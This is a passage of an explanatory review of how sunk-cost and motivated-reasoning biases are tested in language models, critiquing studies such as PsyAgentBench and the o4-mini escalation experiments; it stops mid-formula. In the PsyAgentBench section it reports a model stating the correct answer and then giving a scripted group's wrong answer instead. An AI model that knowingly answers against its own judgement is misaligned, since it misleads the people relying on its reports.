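# Sunk-cost and motivated-reasoning biases in large language models: how they are tested and what the tests show

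## The two biases and how a test for them is built

The sunk-cost effect and motivated reasoning are two common faults in human judgement. Someone showing the sunk-cost effect continues with something because of what they have already put into it, such as sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Someone engaged in motivated reasoning argues toward the conclusion they would like to be true. Psychologists have studied both for decades. In the last few years, researchers have begun using the same test designs, and sometimes the same wording, on large language models. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing.

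### Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, defined the sunk-cost effect as a greater tendency to continue with something after investing in it. In one of their questionnaires, American college students imagined running an airline that has put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is faster and more economical. When asked whether to spend the last 10% of the budget to finish their own plane, 41 of 48 students (85%) said yes. Another group read a similar story in which the airline had not yet spent anything on the plane. An employee suggests using the last $1 million of research funds to build it, although the rival's better plane is already on the market.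 In this group, 10 of 60 students (17%) said yes.

This comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer worried that the second group had refused because a $1 million plane sounds shoddy, so they reran that version with $10 million in place of $1 million. The split was again 10 yes and 50 no. But the airline with the nearly finished project gets a $10 million plane for roughly $1 million more, a better offer than either comparison group had. Some of the 85% may therefore have been sensibly weighing future costs and benefits.

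A simpler case from Arkes and Blumer avoids the problem. You have bought one frozen dinner for $3 and an identical one for $5, both are now hot, and you can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 one. Arkes and Blumer suggest that people don't like to appear wasteful, and throwing out the more expensive dinner looks more wasteful. They also found the effect with real money, at a university theatre that sold season tickets at randomly assigned prices. Full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, compared with about 3.3 for discount buyers. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

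Escalation of commitment, a close relative of the sunk-cost bias, means putting more resources into a failing course of action, especially one you chose yourself. In the founding experiment, reported in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), some participants chose which of two product lines in a struggling company would get extra development money, while others read that somebody else had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the funded line had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided a new sum between the two lines. People gave the most to the funded line when they had picked it themselves and it had failed.

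Later attempts to reproduce that result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) ran Staw's task with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation, as they report in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. Participants put more money into whichever line looked more promising. However, the study left out a step in which Staw's responsible participants had to justify their first choice in writing. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support.

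Whether people show a sunk-cost effect also depends on how they are tested. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse in an actual task. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) let people earn a lottery through real work and then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. 23% kept the worse lottery, and about a third of that came from the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they already own. The human result that researchers compare a model with is therefore much less settled than textbooks suggest.

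### When past spending should count

Counting sunk costs is a mistake because they are the same whether you continue or stop. Suppose finishing a project costs $1 million and the finished product will bring in $0.6 million. If you have spent nothing so far, finishing leaves you $0.4 million down and stopping leaves you level. If you have already spent $9 million, finishing leaves you $9.4 million down and stopping leaves you $9 million down. Stopping is better by $0.4 million in both cases.

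The argument assumes that the $9 million already spent changes nothing about the future, but often it does. For example, money already spent can lower the cost that remains. If the product would bring in $1.2 million, nobody should start a $10 million project to get it, but anybody with only $1 million left to pay should finish, because the remaining cost is small. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes an animal experiment by Maestripieri and Alleva that separates past investment from what is now at stake. Some mother mice nursed eight pups for eight days, and the experimenters then removed four. These mothers defended their litters against an intruder about as hard as mothers who had nursed only four pups throughout, and less hard than mothers who still had eight, so their defense depended on the current litter rather than on how much they had already invested in it.

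Past spending can also carry information. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) consider a project whose total cost nobody knows in advance. Each million spent without finishing it is evidence about how much more it will need. Depending on the project, that evidence may mean that success is close or that it is further off than anyone thought. The amount already spent is uninformative only in the special case where the chance of success stays constant. They add that a person with limited time or money left may have good reason not to start over.

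People who abandon projects also look unreliable to future partners, and the philosopher Ryan Doody argues that wanting to look like a desirable teammate can make it reasonable to honour a sunk cost.

*Mnemonomics*, a theory paper that includes an experiment, describes a less obvious exception. When a decision-maker has forgotten some of the reasons for starting a project, a large past investment is a clue that those reasons were good. In the experiment, people with full information were less keen to finish when they had spent more, but the pattern reversed when the experimenters restricted their memory. A language model can be in the same situation if it has a record of its past actions but not the reasoning behind them.

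These are all legitimate reasons to persist, so a test has to rule them out before persistence can count as a bias. It can do so by stating the remaining cost and the expected return, and keeping both the same whether or not there is a sunk cost.

### Motivated reasoning and rationalisation

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the starting point for much later work, distinguishes the goal of reaching a correct conclusion (an accuracy goal) from the goal of reaching a particular one (a directional goal). People with an accuracy goal tend to use the methods they consider most appropriate. People with a directional goal search memory for the facts and rules most likely to give them the answer they want, and do not notice that the search is one-sided. They still have to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, which limits what they can conclude. For example, extraverts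 who had read that introversion brings academic success came to rate themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts.

Rationalisation means giving reasons for an answer that one has already settled on other grounds. It overlaps with motivated reasoning, in which a directional goal can change the answer a person reaches, but a rationalisation can misreport the source of an answer without changing it. Rationalisation also does not require a wish for a particular answer. A pupil who copies the answer to a sum from a neighbour and then invents the working is rationalising.

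Motivated reasoning is hard to show because people's wishes and prior beliefs usually favor the same conclusion. Smokers who doubt a report on the dangers of smoking may want it to be false, or they may already have believed that smoking is fairly safe. Both explanations predict the same answers, a problem researchers call observational equivalence, which Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda tried to get around it with an article claiming that caffeine is dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. There was no such gap among men, who had nothing at stake, and the gap among women appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. This is decent evidence for a motive, but it assumes that the men and women started with the same beliefs about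 caffeine.

The two biases may also reinforce each other. Arkes and Blumer asked further groups of students to estimate the radar-proof plane's chance of financial success. Those whose airline had already spent the money gave an average of 41 out of 100, compared with 34 for the others. People may talk themselves into optimism to justify going on, or the optimism may come first. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told half of their participants the exact probability of success, which left little room for wishful estimates. Those participants still showed the sunk-cost effect, so neither inflated estimates nor treating past spending as evidence about the odds can fully explain it.

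### What a model has for a past

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses its context, which is all the text so far, including its own output, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process.

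A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. If the model's odds of writing "continue" rather than "stop" are 4 to 1 at temperature 1, they are 4^(1/*T*) to 1 at temperature *T*. The chance of "continue" is therefore 80% at temperature 1, 94% at 0.5 and 67% at 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

Researchers usually ask a model the same question many times and report how often it chose to persist. At temperature 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, so if the probability of persisting rises from 49% to 51%, the reported rate jumps from 0% to 100%, but a rise from 10% to 45% doesn't change it. If the developer exposes the token probabilities, researchers can treat the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number,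 but the two measures may differ.

Many current models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. That reasoning becomes part of the context, so what the model writes early can influence what it writes later.

The same goes for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains that in a typical coding agent, every new request to the model contains all the earlier reasoning, commands and results, so the context grows with each step. Developers can trim this record. In the experiments of *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), later prompts always included the model's earlier commands and their results, but some conditions left out the reasoning behind those commands.

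Within a task, a model's past is whatever text the software gives it, and an experimenter can write that text. A prefilled history consists of earlier turns that the experimenter wrote and presents to the model as its own. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), for example, starts some agents with ten fabricated searches that lead to a dead end. This gives experimenters far more control than they could have over a human volunteer, whose memories they can't edit. It also means that the model didn't do the earlier work and has only read a record of it.

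### Treatment minus control

Nearly all of the tests come down to one subtraction:

**effect = rate of persisting in the treatment − rate of persisting in the control**

The treatment contains the sunk cost or the earlier commitment, and the control is as similar as possible without it. For Arkes and Blumer's airline, the raw counts give an effect of just under 69 percentage points. (Some researchers label the two conditions the other way round. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses "control" for the version in which the model itself made the earlier decision, and "treatment" for the version in which somebody else did.)

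The control can change the conclusion, as another of Arkes and Blumer's questions shows. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 one to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Thirty-three of 61 (54%) chose Michigan anyway, which Arkes and Blumer took as a clear case of the sunk-cost effect. They later asked other students to choose between the same trips as free prizes, worth $100 and $50, and 44 of 86 (51%) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer meant this to test whether it matters that the money is your own, but because the winners had spent nothing, the question also works as the control that the original lacked. The two results differ by only three percentage points. Students may simply have assumed that the more expensive trip must be better.

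Subtracting the control group's result also shrinks another of Arkes and Blumer's findings. When the airline story was about a company called Acme instead of "you", 64% wanted to finish the plane, compared with 85% in the original. Arkes and Blumer took the drop as some support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the effect, but they drew no firm conclusion because the two ski-trip questions had shown no significant difference. Fewer people also wanted to start Acme's plane, 5% compared with 17%. Subtracting the control percentage from the treatment percentage in each version reduces the gap between the versions from about 22 points to about 10.

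### What a positive result could mean

If a model persists more often in the treatment, the most modest conclusion is that its output matches the human pattern. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares the difference in a model's continuation rates with a human difference of about 0.35, or 35 percentage points. The airline story produced a difference twice that size, so whether a model's effect looks "human-sized" depends a lot on which human study is chosen. A match is also weak evidence about the cause. Arkes and Blumer's scenarios are decades old and much discussed, so a model's training data may include them along with the expected result, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated model could reproduce the human answer, or the textbook's correct one, from recall.

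The stronger claim that the earlier commitment caused the persistence requires a control that matches the treatment in everything else. In the search-agent experiment, the comparison agents also begin with ten fabricated searches, with the same number of results per page and a total length within 5% of the treatment's, but the documents have no bearing on the answer. Without that match, a long context alone might explain the result. Showing that the model sticks with a choice because the choice was *its own* also requires an ownership control, which attributes the same earlier decision to the model in one version and to someone else in the other. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) includes this control in a version of Staw's task for a model.

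The most ambitious claim is that the model has something like a motive, meaning that an outcome it favours steers its reasoning, as a wish steers a person's. The model need not feel anything for this to be true. Even a well-controlled test showing that commitment affects the model's choices doesn't establish this claim, because the model might persist only because it is continuing the pattern of the text so far, or treating its earlier choice as evidence that the choice was sound.

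Kunda discussed an experiment about a hit-and-run accident in which a witness says that the car was green. People judging the case usually ignore how common green cars are, but participants who answered as the green-car company's lawyer took this into account and gave much lower estimates of the chance that the car was green when green cars were rare. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but the role may also just have made them think harder. Kunda wrote that distinguishing the two explanations would require showing that people with the same goal use a rule when it helps their side and neglect it when it hurts.

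## Sunk-cost scenarios put to a model as written questions

The simplest way to test a model for the sunk-cost effect is to give it a short story and ask what it would do. One version mentions money already spent on a project, and a second is identical except that it leaves this out. Researchers can put both versions to a model hundreds of times at little cost. If each question starts a new conversation, earlier answers can't influence later ones.

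### The casino table

An early study of this kind, *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz, 2024), tested GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on nine cognitive biases. For the sunk-cost question, the model had to imagine that it had bought $500 of casino chips and lost $150 in 20 minutes at a blackjack table, then choose whether to stay or move to another table. The question had no second version for comparison.

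In one run, Llama 3.1 chose to stay, writing "I have already invested $500 in chips" and adding that switching tables would mean giving up its potential winnings. This sounds like a typical sunk-cost error. It also misdescribes the situation, because the player still has $350 in chips and can use them at any other table. In another run, the model rejected both options and gave cashing out some or all of its chips as its answer.

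Saeedi and colleagues sorted the answers into "elaborate" ones, based on statistical reasoning, and "intuitive" ones, based on mental shortcuts. They measured GPT-4o's accuracy on the sunk-cost question at 82%, with Gemma 2 scoring higher and Llama 3.1 lower.

These scores don't measure a sunk-cost effect. Both options keep the player gambling, so neither abandons the failing course of action, and a sensible player could choose either. Gemma 2 once chose to stay because changing tables doesn't change the odds, which is a good reason, but another time it chose to move, partly in the hope of "a change in momentum", which is superstition. Saeedi and colleagues also don't describe a version in which the player has $350 in chips and hasn't lost anything, so the scores can't show whether the earlier loss affected the answers. The prompts also told the models to answer as "a human participating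 in a social experiment", so Llama 3.1's answers may be predictions of what a human gambler would say.

### PsyAgentBench

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, by independent researcher Joy Bose, describes a much better controlled test. The paper introduces PsyAgentBench, a benchmark that reruns classic psychology experiments on language models. In the sunk-cost experiment, the model reads about a struggling project and decides whether to continue it. One version of the scenario includes a sentence about earlier investment, and the other omits it.

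Bose repeated this comparison in 12 combinations of conditions, or cells. In half of them, the prompt names the psychological experiment that the model is taking part in. In the other half, it presents the same task as routine work, without psychological vocabulary. The story is either the textbook one, which was probably in the model's training data, or one with the same structure but invented projects. The prompt also gives the model no personality, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a skeptical, independent-minded one. Bose ran each cell with 20 random seeds, which changed details such as the order of the questions, and set the temperature to 0.7 so that the answers could vary.

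Another PsyAgentBench experiment shows that naming the experiment in the prompt can change the result. In Solomon Asch's conformity study, volunteers had to say which of three lines matched a reference line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the actors about a third of the time. In Bose's version, five scripted agents give the wrong answer before the model replies. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. It never followed the group in 120 trials when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but followed it 83.3% of the time when the prompt did. In those cases, it first stated the correct line, then gave the group's answer instead.

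When the prompt didn't name Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B showed no general tendency to conform far more than people do, at least on this task. A researcher who had used only the named version would have concluded that it did. Bose can't say whether the model recognised the experiment and acted out the expected result or took the word "conformity" as an instruction. Naming also increased the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. With the textbook story and no personality, the effect was 0.02 without the name and 0.62 with it. Two Llama models, however, followed the group in fewer than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named Asch's experiment.

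The invented stories also guard against contamination. When the prompt named the experiment and gave Llama 3.3 70B the agreeable personality, the model followed the group in 46.2% of trials with Asch's lines, but in only 3.8% when Bose replaced the lines with strings of symbols. The drop is consistent with the model recalling Asch's study. But the Llama models also made more mistakes with the symbols when no group was present, so the symbol task may be harder.

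### No difference in 12 cells

None of these changes produced a sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, the only model that Bose tested for it. The difference in continuation rates was exactly 0.000 in nine of the 12 cells. The other three differences, all with the skeptical personality, were 0.006, −0.013 and −0.019, which amount to one, two and three answers out of the 160 in each cell. The two negative differences are the opposite of a sunk-cost effect, because the model continued slightly less often when the story mentioned earlier investment. Bose's benchmark for people is a difference of about 0.35. Bose also cites Pagliaro, who found only weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

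Naming the experiment may work differently for sunk costs than for conformity. People usually mention sunk costs to warn against them, so the name could discourage the behavior it might otherwise prompt, whereas the name "Asch conformity experiment" doesn't indicate which answer is better. This can't explain the whole result, because the sunk-cost effect was also absent when the prompt didn't name the experiment.

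Finding no continuations in 160 answers doesn't prove that the model would never continue. To see how high the true rate could be, Bose uses the Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion. When the observed count is zero, its upper limit is

**z² / (n + z²)**

where *n* is the number of answers and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 160 answers, this gives 3.84 / 163.84, or 2.3%. If the model really continued 2.3% of the time, it would still produce 160 refusals in a row, but only in about one attempt out of 44.

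The 2.3% limit applies to a single continuation rate, while the sunk-cost effect is the difference between two such rates. Even so, the results rule out an effect anywhere near 35 percentage points for these stories. They are much weaker evidence about sunk-cost stories in general, because Bose used one fixed textbook scenario and one fixed invented scenario. Asking about the same scenario 160 times gives a precise estimate for that scenario but can't show how the model would respond to a different one.

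### When stopping is too obvious

Bose suggests that the model may have shown no effect because it lacks the pride and anticipated regret that lead people to continue, but adds that an experiment like this can't establish that. A simpler possible explanation is a floor effect. The stories state outright that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it is more cost-effective. If that makes the model almost certain to stop, a sunk cost could make continuing much more likely and still leave it too rare to observe.

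The hidden change could be as large as the one measured in people. In Arkes and Blumer's airline questionnaires, the odds of going ahead were about 29 times higher when the airline had already spent most of the budget. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of continuing when there was no sunk cost, the same increase in odds would raise that chance to only 0.3%. A sample of 160 answers would still contain no continuations about 63% of the time.

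This problem is hard to avoid. The clearest way to rule out legitimate reasons to persist is to say that stopping is better, but saying so may give away the answer. People seem less affected by this than models are. Arkes and Blumer's students knew that a rival already sold a better plane, and 17% still wanted to start building their own.

One solution would be to state all the costs but vary them, so that finishing is clearly worthwhile in some stories, a close call in others and clearly wasteful in the rest. A sunk-cost effect would then show up as a shift in the point at which the model switches from finishing to stopping. Researchers could also look at the probabilities behind the model's answers, which can change even when the answers don't.

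### Probabilities that move while the answers stay the same

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) had access to such probabilities in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* They tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that makes quick decisions for other software. Jev receives a question with a list of options, returns a probability for each one, and selects the most probable, without writing text as a chatbot does.

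They gave Jev a sunk-cost task from Arkes and Blumer's paper and an edited version of it, each with and without earlier investment. They also swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", because Jev is sensitive to order in some tasks. Each of the eight resulting conditions received 250 answers. All 2,000 answers were refusals to invest, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would have found no effect at all. The average probability that Jev gave to investing tells a different story:

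| Story | Option listed first | No earlier investment | Earlier investment | Increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | No | 1.00% | 7.12% | 6.12 points |
| Original | Yes | 1.00% | 5.92% | 4.92 points |
| Edited | No | 0.00% | 9.16% | 9.16 points |
| Edited | Yes | 0.00% | 9.39% | 9.39 points |

The 95% intervals around these increases extend at most about 0.3 points in either direction. As with PsyAgentBench, this precision comes from asking the same few questions many times.

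In the original story, earlier investment raised Jev's odds of investing by a factor of roughly six to eight. The estimate is imprecise because Jev returns rounded probabilities and the starting value is so small. The factor is well below the 29 in Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires. Jev's probability of investing rose by only five or six percentage points, but the same factor would raise a probability of 50% to more than 85%. It is not known whether the factor would apply to such an evenly balanced decision, since Imperatrice and colleagues tested only stories in which Jev was already nearly certain to refuse.

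PsyAgentBench could also easily miss an effect as large as the one in Jev's numbers. Suppose that at temperature 1 a chatbot had a 1% probability of continuing without a sunk cost and a 7.12% probability with one. At Bose's temperature of 0.7, these would shrink to about 0.1% and 2.5%. On average, the chatbot would then continue in about four of 160 answers with a sunk cost and in almost none without one, which is close to the smallest effect that 160 answers can reveal. Bose's result and Jev's are therefore compatible, though this doesn't show that gpt-oss-120B has such an effect.

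Small changes in probability can matter because software may act on the probability itself. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically when the model gives its answer a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A drop from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the model's most likely answer stays the same.

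The increase in Jev's probabilities is less clearly a bias. A yes-or-no question about investing, with and without earlier investment, matches Arkes and Blumer's airline story. If Imperatrice and colleagues used that story, some increase in the probability of investing would be reasonable, because the airline with the nearly finished plane has a better investment available. The two versions also differ in whether the company would be continuing a project or starting one, and a model might be more likely to choose continuing for reasons unrelated to money. The edited story is stronger evidence only if it keeps the remaining cost and expected return the same, and the paper doesn't say whether it does.

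The edited story does help with contamination. For another task, Imperatrice and colleagues asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The first must be at least as likely, since everyone in the second category is also in the first. Jev answered the well-known version correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times, so results from a famous question can be misleading. On the sunk-cost task, Jev's answer to both versions was not to invest, so that answer doesn't seem to depend on having seen the original. The effect on its probabilities was larger in the edited story, which suggests that a textbook question may make a model look less biased than it is. But there was only one edited story, so the larger effect could also come from some other detail of its wording.

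### Conflicting reports from other tests

Imperatrice and colleagues cite two other studies of chatbots, which reached different conclusions. He and Liu (2025) found little sensitivity to sunk costs, while Chen and colleagues (2026) found sunk-cost effects whose strength and direction varied with the model and the conditions. An average over several models could therefore be close to zero even if sunk costs affected most of them, and Bose's result for gpt-oss-120B can't be assumed to hold for other models.

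One report of a strong sunk-cost effect has no basis in the study it cites. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that Malberg and colleagues found that language models recommend continuing failing projects when a prompt mentions sunk costs, even when the expected value favors stopping. The cited study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, but the sunk-cost effect was not among them. Its closest test, for escalation of commitment, varies who made an earlier decision, not how much anyone spent.

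In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues took their questions about judgement and decision-making from Malberg's dataset and wrongly list sunk cost as one of the biases it covers. They report that wording meant to trigger a bias shifted three models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. That figure can't be evidence of a sunk-cost effect, because the dataset has no sunk-cost test.

Malberg's dataset does include two tests of related biases. One adapts a puzzle about theatre tickets, in which people who have lost a ticket are less willing to buy another than people who have lost the same amount in cash. Psychologists call this mental accounting, because people seem to charge the second ticket to the same imaginary budget as the first. In the version for models, a company has lost either an investment or an unrelated sum of the same size, and the model decides whether to pay for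 the investment. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* scores each bias from −1 to 1, with positive scores for the human pattern. GPT-4o scored 0.74, so its answers depended heavily on how the money had been lost. But in this puzzle people are reluctant to pay twice for the same thing, whereas the sunk-cost effect makes them pay more for something because they have already paid for it.

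The other test measures the disposition effect, investors' habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. This is closer to the sunk-cost effect, because investors shouldn't base the choice to keep a share on what they paid for it. GPT-4o scored −0.84, a strong tendency in the opposite direction from people's, and the average across all 20 models was also strongly negative.

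## Investment tasks in which the model answers for a failing choice

Staw's investment task varies who first chose to fund a failing division of a company, whereas most written sunk-cost scenarios vary only how much someone has already spent. In the original experiment, people gave the division the most new money when they had chosen it themselves.

Because the answer is an amount of money, the task can also reveal a small bias that a yes-or-no question would miss.

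### The model as investor

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger describe four studies based on this task, with 6,500 trials in total. All four studies used o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

Study 1 is closest to Staw's design. In half of its 2,000 trials, the model plays a financial executive, reads ten years of company figures, and puts $10 million of research money into either Consumer Products or Industrial Products. It then learns how that division did over the next five years and divides another $20 million between the two. In the other half, which controls for ownership of the first decision, the model plays a newly hired executive whose predecessor made the first investment. The comparison is fairly realistic because the model in the first group makes the earlier choice itself instead of reading a prefilled history.

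The originally funded division received these average amounts, out of $20 million:

| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

o4-mini gave a failing division $0.53 million less when it had chosen that division itself, the reverse of Staw's result. But the difference is less than 3% of the money available. The model mostly moved money toward whichever division was doing better. The division's results account for 89% of the variation in the amounts, while who chose the division accounts for less than 0.2%, even including the interaction between the two.

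The small reversal may come from a warning about job security rather than from having made the choice. Barkett and colleagues told the responsible executive that senior managers were watching closely and that keeping the job depended on sound judgement, but gave the new executive no such warning. Staw's participants had only written their names on the case materials. The warning could work as an instruction to be careful, which would make the model follow the results more closely. The averages fit this explanation, since the responsible executive gave slightly less to a failing division and slightly more to a successful one, although the second difference could easily be due to chance.

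Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the warning to half of the executives who made the first choice and half of those who inherited it. If the warning were the cause, it would have the same effect in both groups.

The first investment is also a problem, because Barkett and colleagues picked the predecessor's division at random while the responsible model picked its own. If o4-mini nearly always preferred one division, most of the responsible trials would be about that division, while the inherited trials would be split between the two. A difference in the divisions' figures could then produce a gap of half a million dollars. Researchers could avoid this by pairing each responsible trial with an inherited trial in which the predecessor made the same first choice.

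The models may also recognise Staw's experiment from their training data. The story is still set in 1967 and 1972, which could make it easier to recognise, and no version of the task uses a new story.

Despite these problems, the study is reasonable evidence that o4-mini doesn't escalate in the plain version of the task. The allocations weren't stuck at zero, so a large tendency to favour its own failed choice would have been visible. It is less clear that this makes the model different from people. Some attempts to replicate Staw's result failed or succeeded only partly, and a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results.

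### The model as adviser

In Study 2, the model is a consultant. A vice president has invested $10 million in one of two divisions, and the model is told that it had no part in that decision. Five years later, the vice president asks for advice on a plan for the next $20 million. The plan is either to reinvest in the same division or to shift the money to the other one. When the division funded first has done badly, the model is also told that senior managers are monitoring the decision.

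Barkett and colleagues report that the model "supported escalation" in 26% of the 2,000 trials. That figure adds up the model's support for all of the plans, including those that move money away from the original division:

| Vice president's plan | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reinvest in the same division | 0 of 500 | 28 of 500 |
| Shift to the other division | 63 of 500 | 429 of 500 |

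Of the 520 cases counted as support for escalation, 492 came from trials where the vice president wanted to shift the money. If the model was agreeing with those plans, it was supporting de-escalation.

The individual results are also strange. They imply that the model supported leaving a successful division 86% of the time but a failing one only 13% of the time, even though the same model gave successful divisions more than 70% of the money in Study 1.

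The scoring may have recorded whether the model recommended more money for the original division, whatever the vice president had proposed. The 429 cases would then be sensible objections to abandoning a successful division. But this reading would also mean that the model almost never recommended reinvesting in a successful division when the vice president proposed it. Neither reading explains all four results, and Barkett and colleagues don't say how they classified the advice.

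The zero is easier to interpret because, on either reading, the model never supported the vice president's wish to put more money into a failing division. However, the consultant had no earlier choice to defend. To test for escalation, the study would need a second version in which the consultant had recommended the first investment.

### Two models deciding together

In Study 3, two models discuss the investment for three rounds before a final decision. In 251 trials they are peers who decide jointly, and in 249 trials one is a vice president who decides alone, with the other as an assistant. In every trial, the first investment has failed and responsibility is high. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 99.2% of the trials with peers and 46.2% of those with a hierarchy. They warn that groups of models may reinforce each other's bad decisions instead of correcting them.

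It is impossible to tell how serious this is because the paper never defines escalation. In Study 1, the responsible model gave a failing division between $0 and $8 million of the $20 million. If giving the division any money counts as escalation, most of those trials would qualify and the rate could be near 100%, but if the division has to receive more than half, the rate would be zero.

The reported numbers also conflict. The reported average share of money going to Consumer Products is 0.462 for the hierarchy and 0.992 for the peers, exactly the same as the two escalation rates. The reported overall share is 0.487, but two groups of almost equal size with those averages would have an overall average of about 0.73, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

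Another discrepancy raises the possibility that the labels are reversed. According to the paper, each group would have had about 68 cases of escalation if hierarchy made no difference. But the reported rates add up to 364 cases, or about 182 per group, and 68 is the expected number of trials *without* escalation. This may just be a slip in the text, but if the labels were switched in the analysis, the peers escalated in only 0.8% of trials. The discussion section doesn't settle the matter, since it describes the decisions in Studies 1 to 3 as rational and then calls the peer result perhaps the most concerning.

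Even if the 99.2% figure is correct, it doesn't show that the models were defending their earlier choice. Peer models that have to agree may settle on whatever one of them proposes first. Testing a version in which a predecessor had made the failed investment would help to distinguish these explanations, as would having a single model make the same decision and scoring it in the same way.

### A manager with everything to lose

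Study 4 puts the model under much more pressure. In 2,000 trials, it plays a finance executive who has championed one division for over two decades. It divides $50 million between that division, which is now declining, and a competing one that is gaining momentum. The executive owns stock options tied to the declining division, could lose both job and reputation, is going through a divorce, and has a child's college tuition to pay.

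On average, the model gave 68.95% of the money, or about $34.5 million, to the declining division. In 97.45% of trials, it gave that division at least 60%, which Barkett and colleagues classify as high or very high escalation. They conclude that a model can escalate when its assigned identity is tied to a failing project.

But the experiment has no control condition. Barkett and colleagues compare the average with an even split, which they treat as neutral, but nothing suggests that a model would divide the money evenly without the pressures. The pressures would have had a very large effect if o4-mini gave this division 25% without the personal details, roughly what it gave failing divisions in Study 1, but almost no effect if the company's figures led it to give 65% anyway.

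The second possibility is more plausible than it sounds because the answers are unusually uniform. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least a quarter of the trials gave exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter gave exactly 83.60%. The reported average and spread suggest that nearly all the trials gave one of these two answers. A manager choosing freely would be more likely to pick a round number such as 65%. The model may have calculated these shares from figures in the prompt, or they may come from the way software extracted its answers. Because the 2,000 trials mostly repeat two answers, they are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a different story.

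Even if the pressures caused the high allocations, those allocations might not be escalation of commitment, because the stock options give the executive a reason to favour the declining division that has nothing to do with the past. More investment could raise the value of the options, which would help to pay for the divorce and the tuition. Someone who joined the company yesterday with the same options would have the same incentive. The executive may be letting down the company, but because of a conflict of interest rather than past commitments.

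Researchers could test this by moving the options to the growing division and leaving everything else the same. If the money moved with them, self-interest would be the better explanation. If it stayed with the division the executive had championed, the case for escalation would be much stronger.

The model may also be choosing as its character would. The prompt assigns it the role of a desperate executive and asks it to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, reputation and professional identity. A novelist given the same instructions might write the same decision without thinking it was a good one. Giving the model the same figures without the role, and asking what the company should do, would show whether its own recommendation differs from the character's choice.

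Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is extreme. Study 4 gives developers a reason to avoid assigning a model a character whose interests conflict with its task, but it is poor evidence that o4-mini becomes attached to failing projects.

### One decision, two possible owners

A simpler way to test responsibility is to keep the decision the same and change who made it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Malberg and colleagues, includes such a test. The model reads about a past decision, made by the model itself in one version and by someone else in the other, along with evidence that it should have been made differently. It then states how strongly it intends to change the decision, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The model would show escalation if it were less willing to change its own decision than someone else's.

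This test covers far more situations than the four studies of o4-mini. It has 1,000 pairs of questions spread over 200 management scenarios from 25 industry groups, and GPT-4o filled in the details of each scenario. Malberg and colleagues gave the questions to 20 models, which could reason freely before choosing an answer. Half of the tests listed the options in reverse order.

The score for each pair is

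***k* × (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / max(*a*₁, *a*₂)**

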